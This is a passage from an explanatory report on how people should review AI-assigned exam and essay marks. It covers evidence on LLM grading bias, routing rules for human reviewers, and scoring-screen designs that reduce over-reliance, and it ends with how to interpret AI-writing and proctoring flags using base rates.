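On reflection, the participants preferred to check only some of the tests, but they disagreed about which ones. All four groups considered checking extreme cases, such as tests with zero or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse there. One computer science student checked tests with full points and felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students who had failed because the AI graded too strictly, and found this more satisfying. Each would have missed the errors the other was looking for. If a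 university leaves this choice to its reviewers, some may only raise marks, and a student's result will depend on who reviews the test.

The groups then designed their own screens on paper. All four sorted or grouped the answers so reviewers could focus on the important ones, and some gave borderline cases a separate place. Two groups dropped the accept-or-reject decision for each test and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because having to decide on every test encourages people to regrade every test. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

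These designs reflect the preferences of twelve people aged 20 to 32. Faas and colleagues don't report how many wrong marks participants caught, so nobody knows whether the designs would improve accuracy. The time limit also made careful regrading impossible. If a university removes the "accept" button and keeps no other record of which scripts a person opened, it can't show that anyone looked at a particular student's work, which could matter if the student challenges the mark under data-protection law. The workshops better support the narrower claim that experienced graders who receive a pile of machine-graded answers and no clear role will start grading.

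### Where current models disagree with markers

The best use of a reviewer's time depends on where the AI makes mistakes. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared the marks that three general-purpose AI models gave 761 psychology assignments with the marks that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already given them for students' degrees. The models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) saw no marked examples. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's best prompt on the other 608.

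The best method at each university, whether a single model or a combination, gave the same degree class as the human marker for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 57% at Nottingham and only 37% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models also bunched their marks towards the middle of the scale.

| Mark given by humans (out of 100) | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
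| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First class) | −11.9 |

Two assignments that human markers placed 10 points apart differed by only 2.5 to 3 points, on average, in the machine marks. A second human marker would also tend to shrink the difference somewhat, because an essay with a very high mark is more likely than others to have had a generous first marker. If the two human markers spread their marks equally widely, the expected difference in the second marker's marks is the first marker's difference multiplied by the correlation between them. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 from earlier research on psychology degrees, so a second human marker would be expected to place the two assignments roughly 5 to 9 points apart, further apart than the models did.

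The researchers warned the models that they tended to bunch marks and told them to use the full scale, but no model became more accurate. Giving the models the full marking rubric didn't help either, and it made Gemini worse. Adding a constant to each mark helped when a model was too harsh overall. Stretching the marks to restore their natural spread increased the average error because it also magnified the model's individual mistakes.

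The three models also erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would have expected 19% if the errors were independent. A university that uses one model to check another will therefore often get agreement on a wrong mark.

In a smaller study reported by Times Higher Education, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. Like the models in the psychology study, they marked weak essays too high and strong essays too low. But their average marks were mostly higher than the human ones, while the psychology models' were lower. A university can't assume from either study that a chatbot will be lenient or harsh overall.

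Both studies concern general-purpose models. A newer model, or a scoring engine trained on thousands of human-scored answers to the same question, may behave differently. Corsi and colleagues advise universities to test a system on their own assignments and to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

### Choosing which outputs people read

A school can avoid over-reliance on AI during a first reading by having a person score the work before anyone looks at the AI's score. New Jersey used a version of this on its state tests. According to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, the state began around 2016 to give each piece of writing one human score and one machine score, and sent it to a second human if the two were far apart. Comparing the scores can catch a tired scorer's mistake, and the scorer can't defer to a score she hasn't seen. Having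 the person score first may also carry a lighter legal burden in some cases. The AI Act's examples of systems that can fall outside the high-risk category include software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

The drawback is that people still read everything. A discrepancy rule can also waste second readings if the machine gives most essays similar marks. With models like those in the psychology study, a rule that sent every essay with a ten-mark gap to a second reader would pick out many First-class essays that the first marker had judged correctly. If the first scorer sees the machine's number and can revise her own, anchoring returns, so a second person should resolve the discrepancy by reading the work without seeing either score.

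Many classroom tools work in the opposite order, with the AI scoring first and a teacher reviewing and approving every score before students see it. This suits small batches, when the teacher has time to read each piece properly. It offers much less protection when she has 200 essays to return by Monday, even though she still approves every score. Graders in the Faas workshops also found that they couldn't regrade everything in the time they had.

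Large testing programmes usually have people read only some of the scripts. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reported that New Hampshire normally sent 15% to 25% of essays to human scorers but was temporarily returning to human scoring for all of them. Cambium Assessment, the contractor for New Jersey's new tests in 2026, assumed that people would score 25% of responses. A year earlier, machines alone had scored about 90% of essays on the state's tests. These percentages show how much work people do, but a quarter of the scripts can contain most of the errors or very few, depending on the rule for choosing which scripts people read.

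#### Low confidence

Low-confidence routing sends a response to a human scorer when the engine's confidence score falls below a cut-off. The Texas Education Agency routes responses with the lowest tenth of confidence scores, along with a random tenth of responses, and hides the engine's scores from the human scorers. This kind of routing depends on a confidence score fitted to real disagreements between the engine and human scorers.

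A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to which marks a teacher should check. Corsi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in every mark, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude's answers averaged 60, GPT's 77 and Gemini's 88, and each model gave nearly the same figure whatever the assignment. Claude's confidence was unrelated to its errors. GPT and Gemini were slightly more confident when their marks were further from the human mark. A school that sent teachers every essay with a stated confidence below 70 would send them nearly all the essays Claude marked and none of those Gemini marked.

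Running the same model again doesn't solve the problem either. Corsi and colleagues set the models to minimise randomness and had them mark 165 assignments five times. The marks were almost identical each time, including the wrong ones.

#### Scores near the pass mark

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) scores a national writing test with an automated engine and concentrates its human reviewers on responses near the pass boundary. It chose these responses because errors there can change a student's result and because the engine agreed with people less often. Markers also read every response that the engine had flagged as low-confidence, for instance because it was repetitive or too short. If one of a student's two pieces of writing qualified for review, they read both. For the May 2025 test, NZQA contracted 43 experienced markers, who scored 20,128 responses without seeing the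 engine's scores.

For this test, "near" meant no more than 1.5 score points from the boundary, according to NZQA. The engine marked more than 55,000 assessments, and NZQA says people checked over a third of them. If the human and engine results differ, the human result stands, according to NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau*. The markers can't see the engine's score, so they can't over-rely on it.

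In 2026, markers also read a sample of responses that the engine had scored 1 or 4 on its scale from 0 to 4. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), an independent evaluation that NZQA commissioned, found that the engine and the human marker gave the same score on 80% of individual rubric elements. For total scores out of 16, 40% matched exactly and 84.5% were within one point. Dong and Darr warn that these figures don't estimate the engine's accuracy on all responses, because the scripts were selected partly for being hard to mark. They recommend that NZQA consider using a random sample to estimate that accuracy.

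They also suggest that NZQA could review how many scripts near the cut scores need human marking, because agreement on those scripts was high. NZQA should be careful about reducing human marking on this evidence alone. One point can separate a pass from a fail, so high agreement to within a point may hide many changed results. A more useful figure would be the number of students who passed or failed because a person replaced the engine's score.

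Routing near the boundary also assumes that a response which belongs there will get a machine score close to it, which can be badly wrong with a general-purpose chatbot. The models in the psychology study marked First-class work about 12 points too low on average, so an essay worth 75 might get 63. If a university had people review every essay with a machine mark from 67 to 73, to protect the First-class boundary at 70, nobody would read that essay. Routing the highest and lowest machine scores would miss it too, because its score is in the middle.

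Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, has called for a person to reassess the writing of any student who fails the AI-scored sections, according to the article GovTech republished. This rule protects students from undeserved fails, the most harmful kind of error, but leaves every undeserved pass in place. A testing body that adopts it should say openly that it treats the two errors differently.

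#### Random samples

A testing programme needs to have a random sample of scripts reviewed, even if most reviewers work on scripts with low-confidence scores or scores near a boundary. Reviewing those scripts only measures how the engine performs on them. A random sample gives an estimate for all scripts, because each has the same chance of selection, including those that the engine scored confidently and wrongly. It is a poor way to correct individual scores, because most of the scripts in it already have the right score.

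### How many errors routing leaves behind

Suppose an engine scores 100,000 essays and gets 4,000 wrong. The testing body sends 25,000 of the essays to human reviewers. Its rule for selecting them works well, and they contain 2,400 of the errors. Reviewers correct 70% of the wrong scores they see, which is 1,680, and leave the other 720 unchanged. The other 1,600 errors are among the 75,000 essays that nobody read. In total, 2,320 students still have a wrong score.

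Better reviewing can reduce the 720 errors that reviewers see but don't correct, but it has no effect on the 1,600 they never see. In this example, if reviewers corrected 90% of the errors they saw instead of 70%, 1,840 errors would remain. If the body instead improved its routing so that reviewers saw 3,200 of the errors and still corrected 70%, slightly fewer would remain (1,760).

Reviewers also change some correct scores. The table is based on the assumption that they change 2% of the correct scores they read and fix 70% of the wrong ones under every arrangement.

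| Arrangement | Essays read | Wrong scores read | Wrong scores left | Right scores spoiled | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Random 25% | 25,000 | 1,000 | 3,300 | 480 | 3,780 |
| Targeted 25% | 25,000 | 2,400 | 2,320 | 452 | 2,772 |
| Review of everything | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,920 | 3,120 |

Reviewing every score takes four times as much reading as targeted routing and leaves more students with a wrong score, because reviewers see 96,000 correct scores and change 1,920 of them to wrong ones. The number of wrong scores depends on the assumption that reviewers spoil 2% of the correct scores they see. If they spoiled less than about 1.5%, full review would leave fewer wrong scores than targeted routing. If they spoiled more than about 7.4% of the correct scores in the targeted group, their work would add more errors than it removed.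 A testing body that doesn't know this rate can't tell whether its reviewers are helping.

The same standard applies to scoring without AI. If people scoring all 100,000 essays from scratch got 5% wrong, they would leave 5,000 errors, more than the engine left without any review. When NZQA decided to go ahead with automated marking, its human benchmarks were 87% agreement when people check-marked end-of-year exams and 75% when external moderators checked school-based assessments. Those tasks differed from the writing test, so the figures give only a rough idea of what to expect from human markers on it.

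The table also depends on its being settled which scores are wrong. To estimate the 70% and the 2%, a testing body needs essays with benchmark scores, which several qualified people agreed on after scoring the essays independently.

The body also needs a random sample of the unread essays to estimate how many errors they contain, which is 1,600 here. A sample of 1,000 from the 75,000 unread essays would contain about 21 errors on average. Chance alone would usually put the count somewhere between 12 and 30, which would imply between 900 and 2,250 errors in the whole unread group. The scorers should not see the engine's scores for this sample either. If they did, and accepted 30% of the errors as correct, they would find about 15 errors instead of 21, and the body would conclude that the scores on its unread essays were more accurate than they are.

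### Writing the job down

A testing body that uses routing could define the reviewer's job like this: "Score each response against the rubric without seeing the engine's score. Your score replaces the engine's, whether it is higher or lower. Take the time a normal reading needs. You are not responsible for responses that we did not send you." Under this definition, the scorer can change the result and does not have to guess whether she is meant to grade or to supervise. Because she is not responsible for responses she was not sent, the body must name someone else, such as a scoring manager, to answer for those scores and use the random sample to monitor them.

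A university needs to describe the reviewer's job differently if its examiners check AI marks on dissertations or essays that count towards a degree. It has good reason to have a person mark this work first, since the models in the psychology study did worst on the strongest and weakest students. If the machine's mark then differs widely from the examiner's, a second reader can mark the work afresh. The university should tell her that the machine tends to pull marks towards the middle, so that she doesn't treat its lower mark as evidence against a high one.

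A teacher with 30 essays usually has to set her own rules. If the marks count towards a grade, she can score the essays before opening the AI's scores and ask a colleague to read any essay where the two scores differ widely. If she doesn't have time to read them all, she can use the AI's scores for practice work only and tell students that nobody has checked them. A quick look at each score would let her say that a person had reviewed the work, but it would give students little protection.

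## Designing the scoring screen

A screen that opens with the AI's score already filled in can undermine a school's instruction to scorers to judge each essay for themselves. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting AI advice that make people check it more carefully. Most of their participants were crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also notes that most over-reliance studies used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer, whereas an essay score is a judgement on a scale. These results can therefore help a school choose which designs to try, but they don't show how much any of them would improve its marking.

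### Whether the scorer sees the AI's score first

Hiding the AI's score until the scorer enters her own keeps it from anchoring her first score. If she gives an essay 5 out of 6 and then sees that the AI gave it a 3, she also has a reason to find out why the scores differ. Researchers call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they accept the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 crowdworkers. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, but named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they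 saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who never saw its advice. Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain on questions the AI got wrong. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about a fifth of questions. Trained scorers should lose less accuracy by relying on their own judgment, because they are better at scoring essays than these participants were at judging meals.

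The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. The drop in over-reliance from 64% to 48% applies only to finding the ingredient. For the full decision, including the replacement, the drop was smaller and not significant.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 crowdworkers two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans or sweets to count by eye. Participants first answered alone, then read advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong about half the time. When ordinary advice was wrong and differed from a participant's own answer, the participant switched to it 56% of the time.

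Answering first doesn't stop people from deferring to the advice afterwards. But only 36% of the first LSAT answers were right, so many of these people swapped one wrong answer for another. Because every group answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done if they had seen the advice immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares forcing designs in AI-assisted writing, which is a different task from scoring.

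A scorer with 200 essays may also learn to enter any number just to see the AI's score. The best protection is to make her first score count, either as the final score or as one of two scores that a second reader compares. If the system stores her first score and any revision, the school can also calculate her weight of advice.

### A point, a range or a disagreement notice

A single number, such as 3 out of 6, gives the scorer an exact point to move towards. A range of 3 to 4 might influence her less, and it better reflects how two good scorers can differ by a point. But a range can still anchor her, and one wide enough to be reliable, such as 2 to 5, would give her almost no useful information.

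A disagreement notice appears only after the rater has scored the essay, and only if her score and the AI's are far apart. It doesn't include the AI's score, although she can sometimes work out whether that score was higher or lower than hers. If she gave 5 out of 6 and the notice shows a gap of at least two points, the AI must have given 3 or less.

None of the experiments in this section compared a single figure with a range or a disagreement notice. The closest test is a version of the jar task in which Bo and colleagues left the final figure out of the advice. Participants saw the steps of the estimate and had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first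 answer. Some people probably ignored the advice because it took too much work to use, and scorers might ignore a vague notice for the same reason.

The size of the score difference that triggers a notice also matters. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that two people who graded the same 171 answers with the same detailed rubric gave identical scores on only about 45% of them. If an AI and a scorer disagreed as often as those two graders did, a notice for every difference would appear on about 110 of 200 answers, and the scorer would soon stop reading it. A testing body can use its own double-scored scripts to find a gap that trained scorers rarely exceed, and set the threshold there.

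### Showing confidence

A confidence score could help a scorer decide where to spend her time. It is easy to display, but it can discourage her from checking an AI score that is wrong but shown with high confidence.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the effect of showing people an AI's confidence and explanations, in a project with 1,626 crowdworkers. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. But no group in the main study saw the answer without the confidence, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the confidence score.

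The AI's confidence, which the researchers had calibrated, was also unusually informative. The AI got seven wrong among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, and one wrong among the other 25. The chatbots in the psychology marking study showed no such pattern, so a school that displayed their confidence would mostly be reassuring markers without helping them find errors.

People also interpret the same percentage differently. In written comments, 24 participants described a personal cut-off for trusting the AI. The average was between 83% and 90%, depending on the task, but some were as low as 65%. Two scorers with cut-offs this far apart would give an essay marked "85% confident" very different amounts of attention. A testing body can avoid this by choosing the cut-off itself and having the software open a blank scoring form for any essay below it.

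Buçinca and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a message showed the AI's confidence only when it was low. People who saw this message did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

A designer can also colour the most uncertain words in a language model's output. Bo and colleagues tried this on the LSAT questions, along with two other changes to the advice. One added a standing reminder to verify the information, and the other reworded the advice to imply the recommended answer without naming it.

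| LSAT questions | Ordinary advice | Reminder | Uncertain words coloured | Answer not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| First rate divided by second | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Colouring made people follow bad advice less often. They also appeared to follow good advice less often, but that drop wasn't statistically significant. They rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow it than after right ones. One likely reason is that the colours mark uncertainty about which word to use rather than whether a claim is true. A model can assign similar probabilities to "weak" and "limited" but a high probability to a wrong judgement of the essay.

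The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio in the bottom row. This is weak evidence for adding one to a scoring screen, because it was one significant result (p = 0.04) among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, and the reminder didn't improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning after a while.

### Rationales and highlighted evidence

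A rationale can make an AI score easier to check, but it can also just make the score more convincing, which is mainly what Bansal and colleagues found. They highlighted the words behind the AI's judgement of a review and gave short written arguments for its LSAT answers. Neither improved people's overall accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions, but slightly more accurate on book reviews. The tutors who judged praise also followed wrong verdicts more often when the AI added a written explanation.

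In the comments the researchers analysed, 29 participants said they used the highlights to read faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. One example review opened with praise but ended with a complaint. A participant who read only the highlighted opening would miss the complaint and agree with the AI that the review was positive.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argued that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easier than doing the task alone.

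They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and an AI that picked the right one 80% of the time. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, so they could follow it and notice where it crossed a wall. Others read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which took far more effort to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across the five studies, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

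A scorer can confirm that an essay contains something more quickly than she can confirm that it doesn't. If the AI's rationale is "The essay answers an opposing view in paragraph 4", a highlight lets her check the claim in seconds. If it is "The essay does not answer an opposing view", no highlight can help, because she has to read the whole essay. For a claim that something is present, the software can link to the passage and confirm that any quotation appears in the essay. For a claim that something is missing, the screen can leave that part of the rubric for the scorer to judge without a suggestion.

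The screen could also phrase the rationale as a question, such as "Does the essay answer an opposing view?" *AI Watchdog* cites an earlier study in which people judged claims better when the AI presented its assessment as a question than as an explanation. That study didn't involve marking, but questions fit naturally beside a rubric.

A rationale should also match the rubric and the score. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* describes a classroom pilot in which the platform scored some students out of 20 on one teacher's 10-point assessment. Another teacher found that the platform had taken off points for things that weren't in the rubric. Software can prevent both mistakes by accepting scores only for criteria the teacher has entered and adding up the total itself.

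### What it costs to accept or change a score

If changing a score takes more work than accepting it, a scorer has a reason to accept it when she is unsure.

*Bias in the Loop* tested this directly. Annotators looked at tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports and checked a figure they believed an AI had extracted from each. All of them could mark the figure as correct or incorrect, but half also had to type in the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect". The researchers measured performance on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

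The extra effort of typing a correction discouraged both necessary and unnecessary changes. People who had to type one missed more errors, which the paper's abstract stresses, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI.

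Whether requiring a correction makes a school's scores more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI gets ten of 200 scores wrong, and the requirement makes reviewers miss 10 percentage points more of the errors but wrongly change 2 points fewer of the right scores. Reviewers would then miss one more error and wrongly change about four fewer right scores. The extra effort could therefore improve overall accuracy when the AI is very good, but it would do so by making reviewers pay less attention to the errors they are there to catch. A school that wants fewer unnecessary changes would do better to improve the rubric or its examples.

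The researchers suggest having one group judge whether a figure is right and another correct it, so that rejecting a figure creates no extra work for the first group. Some graders in the Faas workshops also separated these two jobs. A simpler remedy for scoring is to make agreeing with the AI take as many clicks as disagreeing, for example by having every scorer choose a number from 0 to 6.

Half the annotators could earn a bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. This had no meaningful effect, which is less than the theory of effort and benefit would suggest. The bonus was only 75 pence and most people couldn't win it, so a reward that was larger or easier to win might have worked.

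The annotators corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which figures count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Putting the rubric beside an essay may likewise help scorers less than designers expect, unless scorers have to use it to enter a score.

### Batch acceptance and defaults

If the score box already contains the AI's score, a scorer who does nothing accepts it. A button that accepts a whole class's scores at once lets a teacher approve scores for essays she never opened. If each of 30 scores has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 79% chance that she approves at least one wrong score with that click.

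The experiments in this section don't measure how either feature affects marking. Participants had to respond to every item separately, so no group accepted suggestions in bulk. The design in which people clicked to see the AI's suggestion did change a default, but the default hid the advice instead of filling in an answer.

The main objection to both features is about record-keeping. After a batch acceptance, the log can list 30 scores as "reviewed" when nobody has read the work. A blank score box forces the scorer to choose a number, although she can still choose carelessly. If a school keeps the batch button for practice exercises, the software should mark those scores as unreviewed, both in the log and where students see them.

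### Where to put the friction

Designs that make people think usually take longer to use, and scorers may resent them. In the meal experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the AI's suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants rated all three changes to the advice as less helpful than ordinary advice. Teachers in the classroom pilot also asked for fewer clicks.

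The evidence that people dislike forcing is mixed, though. In the meal experiment, average ratings of trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but not significantly so. People who enjoy demanding thought liked forcing less, but it helped them at least as much as it helped the others. With forcing, the rate at which they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. The others' rate fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. Their results give that worry some support, since only the people who enjoy demanding thought improved on the full decision. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

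Some kinds of friction add more time than others. A 30-second wait before each score would add 100 minutes to a batch of 200 essays. Hiding the AI's score until the scorer enters her own adds almost no time if she has to read each essay anyway. It seems slow only compared with a screen that lets her skip the reading.

Designers can also limit friction to a minority of cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only where it is likely to improve the final decision substantially. A school knows in advance which marks have serious consequences, such as those that count towards a degree. Uncertain cases are harder to identify. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that researchers still struggle to get reliable uncertainty estimates from language models.

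Making people doubt the AI is also not enough. Bansal and colleagues tested a design that showed people reasons for the alternative answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. When the AI is unsure about an essay, the scorer therefore needs both a warning and time to read the essay in full.

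Selective friction could lead scorers to check essays shown on an ordinary screen even less if they learn that this screen means the AI is confident. Opening the blank form for some randomly chosen essays as well would make that inference less reliable.

### One essay on two screens

Suppose a student has to argue whether her town should close Mill Street to cars. The rubric gives up to two points each for taking a position, supporting it with evidence and answering an opposing view. She answers the shopkeepers' worries in her last paragraph, but without a signal phrase such as "some people argue". A panel of experienced scorers would give her 2, 1 and 2, a total of 5. The AI doesn't recognize the last paragraph as an answer to an opposing view and gives her 2, 1 and 0, a total of 3.

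| Element | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | Behind a link: "View response" | Open in full |
| AI score | "AI score: 3/6" | Hidden |
| Confidence | "91% confident" | None |
| Rationale | "Clear position with some support. Does not answer an opposing view." | None |
| Score entry | "3" already filled in | Three blank rows: "Takes a position", "Supports it with evidence", "Answers an opposing view", each with buttons for 0, 1 and 2 |
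| To agree | "Accept" | Choose three scores, then "Save my scores" |
| To disagree | "Change score", then a new number and "Give a reason (required)" | The same steps as agreeing |
| Whole class | "Accept all 30" | No button |
| If totals differ by 2 or more | Nothing | "Your total and the AI's differ by 2 or more points. Reread the essay for 'Answers an opposing view', then score that row again." |

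Of the experiments discussed here, only the one on tutors studied people judging educational work, and its evidence is about showing a rationale. The evidence for hiding the score, showing confidence and equalising the effort comes from crowdworkers doing other tasks. The disagreement notice, the empty score box and the missing batch button are inferred from those results. None of the experiments compared Screen A with Screen B as a whole.

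On Screen A, the scorer reads the rationale, opens the essay and skims the first half. She finds a clear position and some support, as the AI did, and clicks "Accept" after 20 seconds, so the student loses two points. If she had read to the end and thought the essay deserved a 5, she would have had to write a reason for changing the score, and the AI's 3 might still have led her to give a 4.

On Screen B, she spends four minutes reading and enters 2, 1 and 2. The notice prompts her to reread the last paragraph. The third row is blank again, so keeping her score takes one click, the same as changing it. She chooses 2 again, and the student gets a total of 5.

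Screen B fails if the scorer also overlooks the last paragraph and enters 2, 1 and 0, or if she is tired and clicks the middle button in every row without reading. In both cases her total is 3, the same as the AI's, so no notice appears.

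## Acting on cheating and AI-writing flags

A scorer who doubts an AI's score of 3 out of 6 can check it by reading the essay. A lecturer can't check a label of "84% AI-written" the same way, because she didn't see the essay being written and the text may not show who wrote it. Many teachers face this problem. According to a Center for Democracy and Technology poll cited in The Independent's *What happens when students are falsely accused of cheating using AI?*, 43% of American teachers of grades six to twelve used AI detectors in 2024–25.

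### What the flags measure

Remote-proctoring software records a student's webcam, microphone and computer activity during an exam, and marks moments that fit its rules for suspicious behaviour. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how one widely used product did this. Proctorio combined measures such as sound, eye movement and copying and pasting into a suspicion level from 0 to 100, and by default labelled 60 or more as high. The teacher decided how much each measure counted and could change this even after the exam. In an experiment, one student's recording scored 36 with the default settings and 62 when the researchers gave sound more weight. The score therefore shows how unusual a student's behaviour was under particular settings. The software flagged some students because of noise outside, and others because they looked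 down to work on paper.

An AI-writing percentage usually describes the text. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, added an AI detector in 2023. According to the University of Notre Dame Australia's *Interpreting Turnitin's AI Writing Report*, the detector's percentage is the share of long-form prose that it classes as AI-generated, which may differ from the share of the whole document. If an essay has 1,500 words of long-form prose, a score of 40% means the software classed about 600 of them as AI-generated.

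Other products calculate different things. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, then assigns the most likely label with low, medium or high confidence. Pangram splits a text into segments and scores each one before labeling the whole. A lecturer who sees "98% AI" therefore needs to know which product produced the number before she can interpret it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that she might take it as the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing.

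### Common misreadings

The most damaging mistake is to read the percentage as the probability of guilt. A Turnitin score of 84% means that the software highlighted 84% of the text it assessed. It can highlight a whole essay in error, or highlight only a single page that the student did paste in.

Turnitin's confidence threshold makes this mistake easier. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that sentence scores must together reach a 98% threshold before the tool highlights them. It then tells students that if the tool reports 40% AI text, the tool is 98% confident in that figure. A lecturer could easily conclude that only 2% of accused students are innocent, when that share also depends on how many students used AI, which the threshold doesn't take into account. The same page says the university was still seeking details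 of how Turnitin calculates these figures.

Some staff treat a flag as a finding of misconduct. Even a correct flag only shows that software contributed to the wording, which the rules may allow. The Independent reports that Marley Stevens, a student in the US state of Georgia, got a zero and lost her scholarship after a detector flagged her paper. She had used Grammarly, a writing tool her university recommended.

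Staff can also assume that unflagged work contains no AI-generated text. Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* warned lecturers that a low or zero score doesn't rule it out. Turnitin produces no score for submissions under 300 words or over 15,000.

Turnitin said it would mark AI scores between 1% and 20% with an asterisk because its tests had found more false positives in that range, according to an update quoted in Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks*. A lecturer who doesn't know this might think the asterisk means "a little AI" when it means the score is less reliable.

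### Why most flags can be false

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a system flags. A reviewer assessing a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the flag is right. To calculate it, she also needs the base rate, the share of all students who broke the rules.

Suppose students sit an online exam 10,000 times and cheat in 2% of the sittings, or 200. The software correctly flags 160 (80%) of those, but it also flags 490 (5%) of the 9,800 honest sittings. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 160 out of 650, or about 25%. A proctor who treated every flag as proof would accuse about three innocent students for every one who cheated. If the software flagged only 1% of honest sittings, there would be 98 false flags and the positive predictive value would rise to 62%.

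| Sittings with cheating | True flags | False flags at a 5% rate | Share of flags that are right | False flags at a 1% rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 98 | 62% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 90 | 90% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 87% | 70 | 97% |

The base rate for AI writing is probably much higher than 2%. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of the Australian university work it checked between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI writing, and that 10% was more than 80% AI-written, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). These figures include errors by Turnitin's own detector and AI use that lecturers allowed. A higher base rate makes flags far more trustworthy, but many innocent students are still flagged. In the table, raising the rate from 2% to 30% only reduces the number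 of honest sittings flagged from 490 to 350.

Human review doesn't remove the problem either. In the first example, suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the true flags and dismiss 90% of the false ones. They would punish 144 cheats and 49 innocent students, so about a quarter of those punished would be innocent.

### Why a second detector adds little

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 128 of the 160 cheats but only about 25 of the 490 innocent students, so 84% of the students flagged by both detectors would have cheated.

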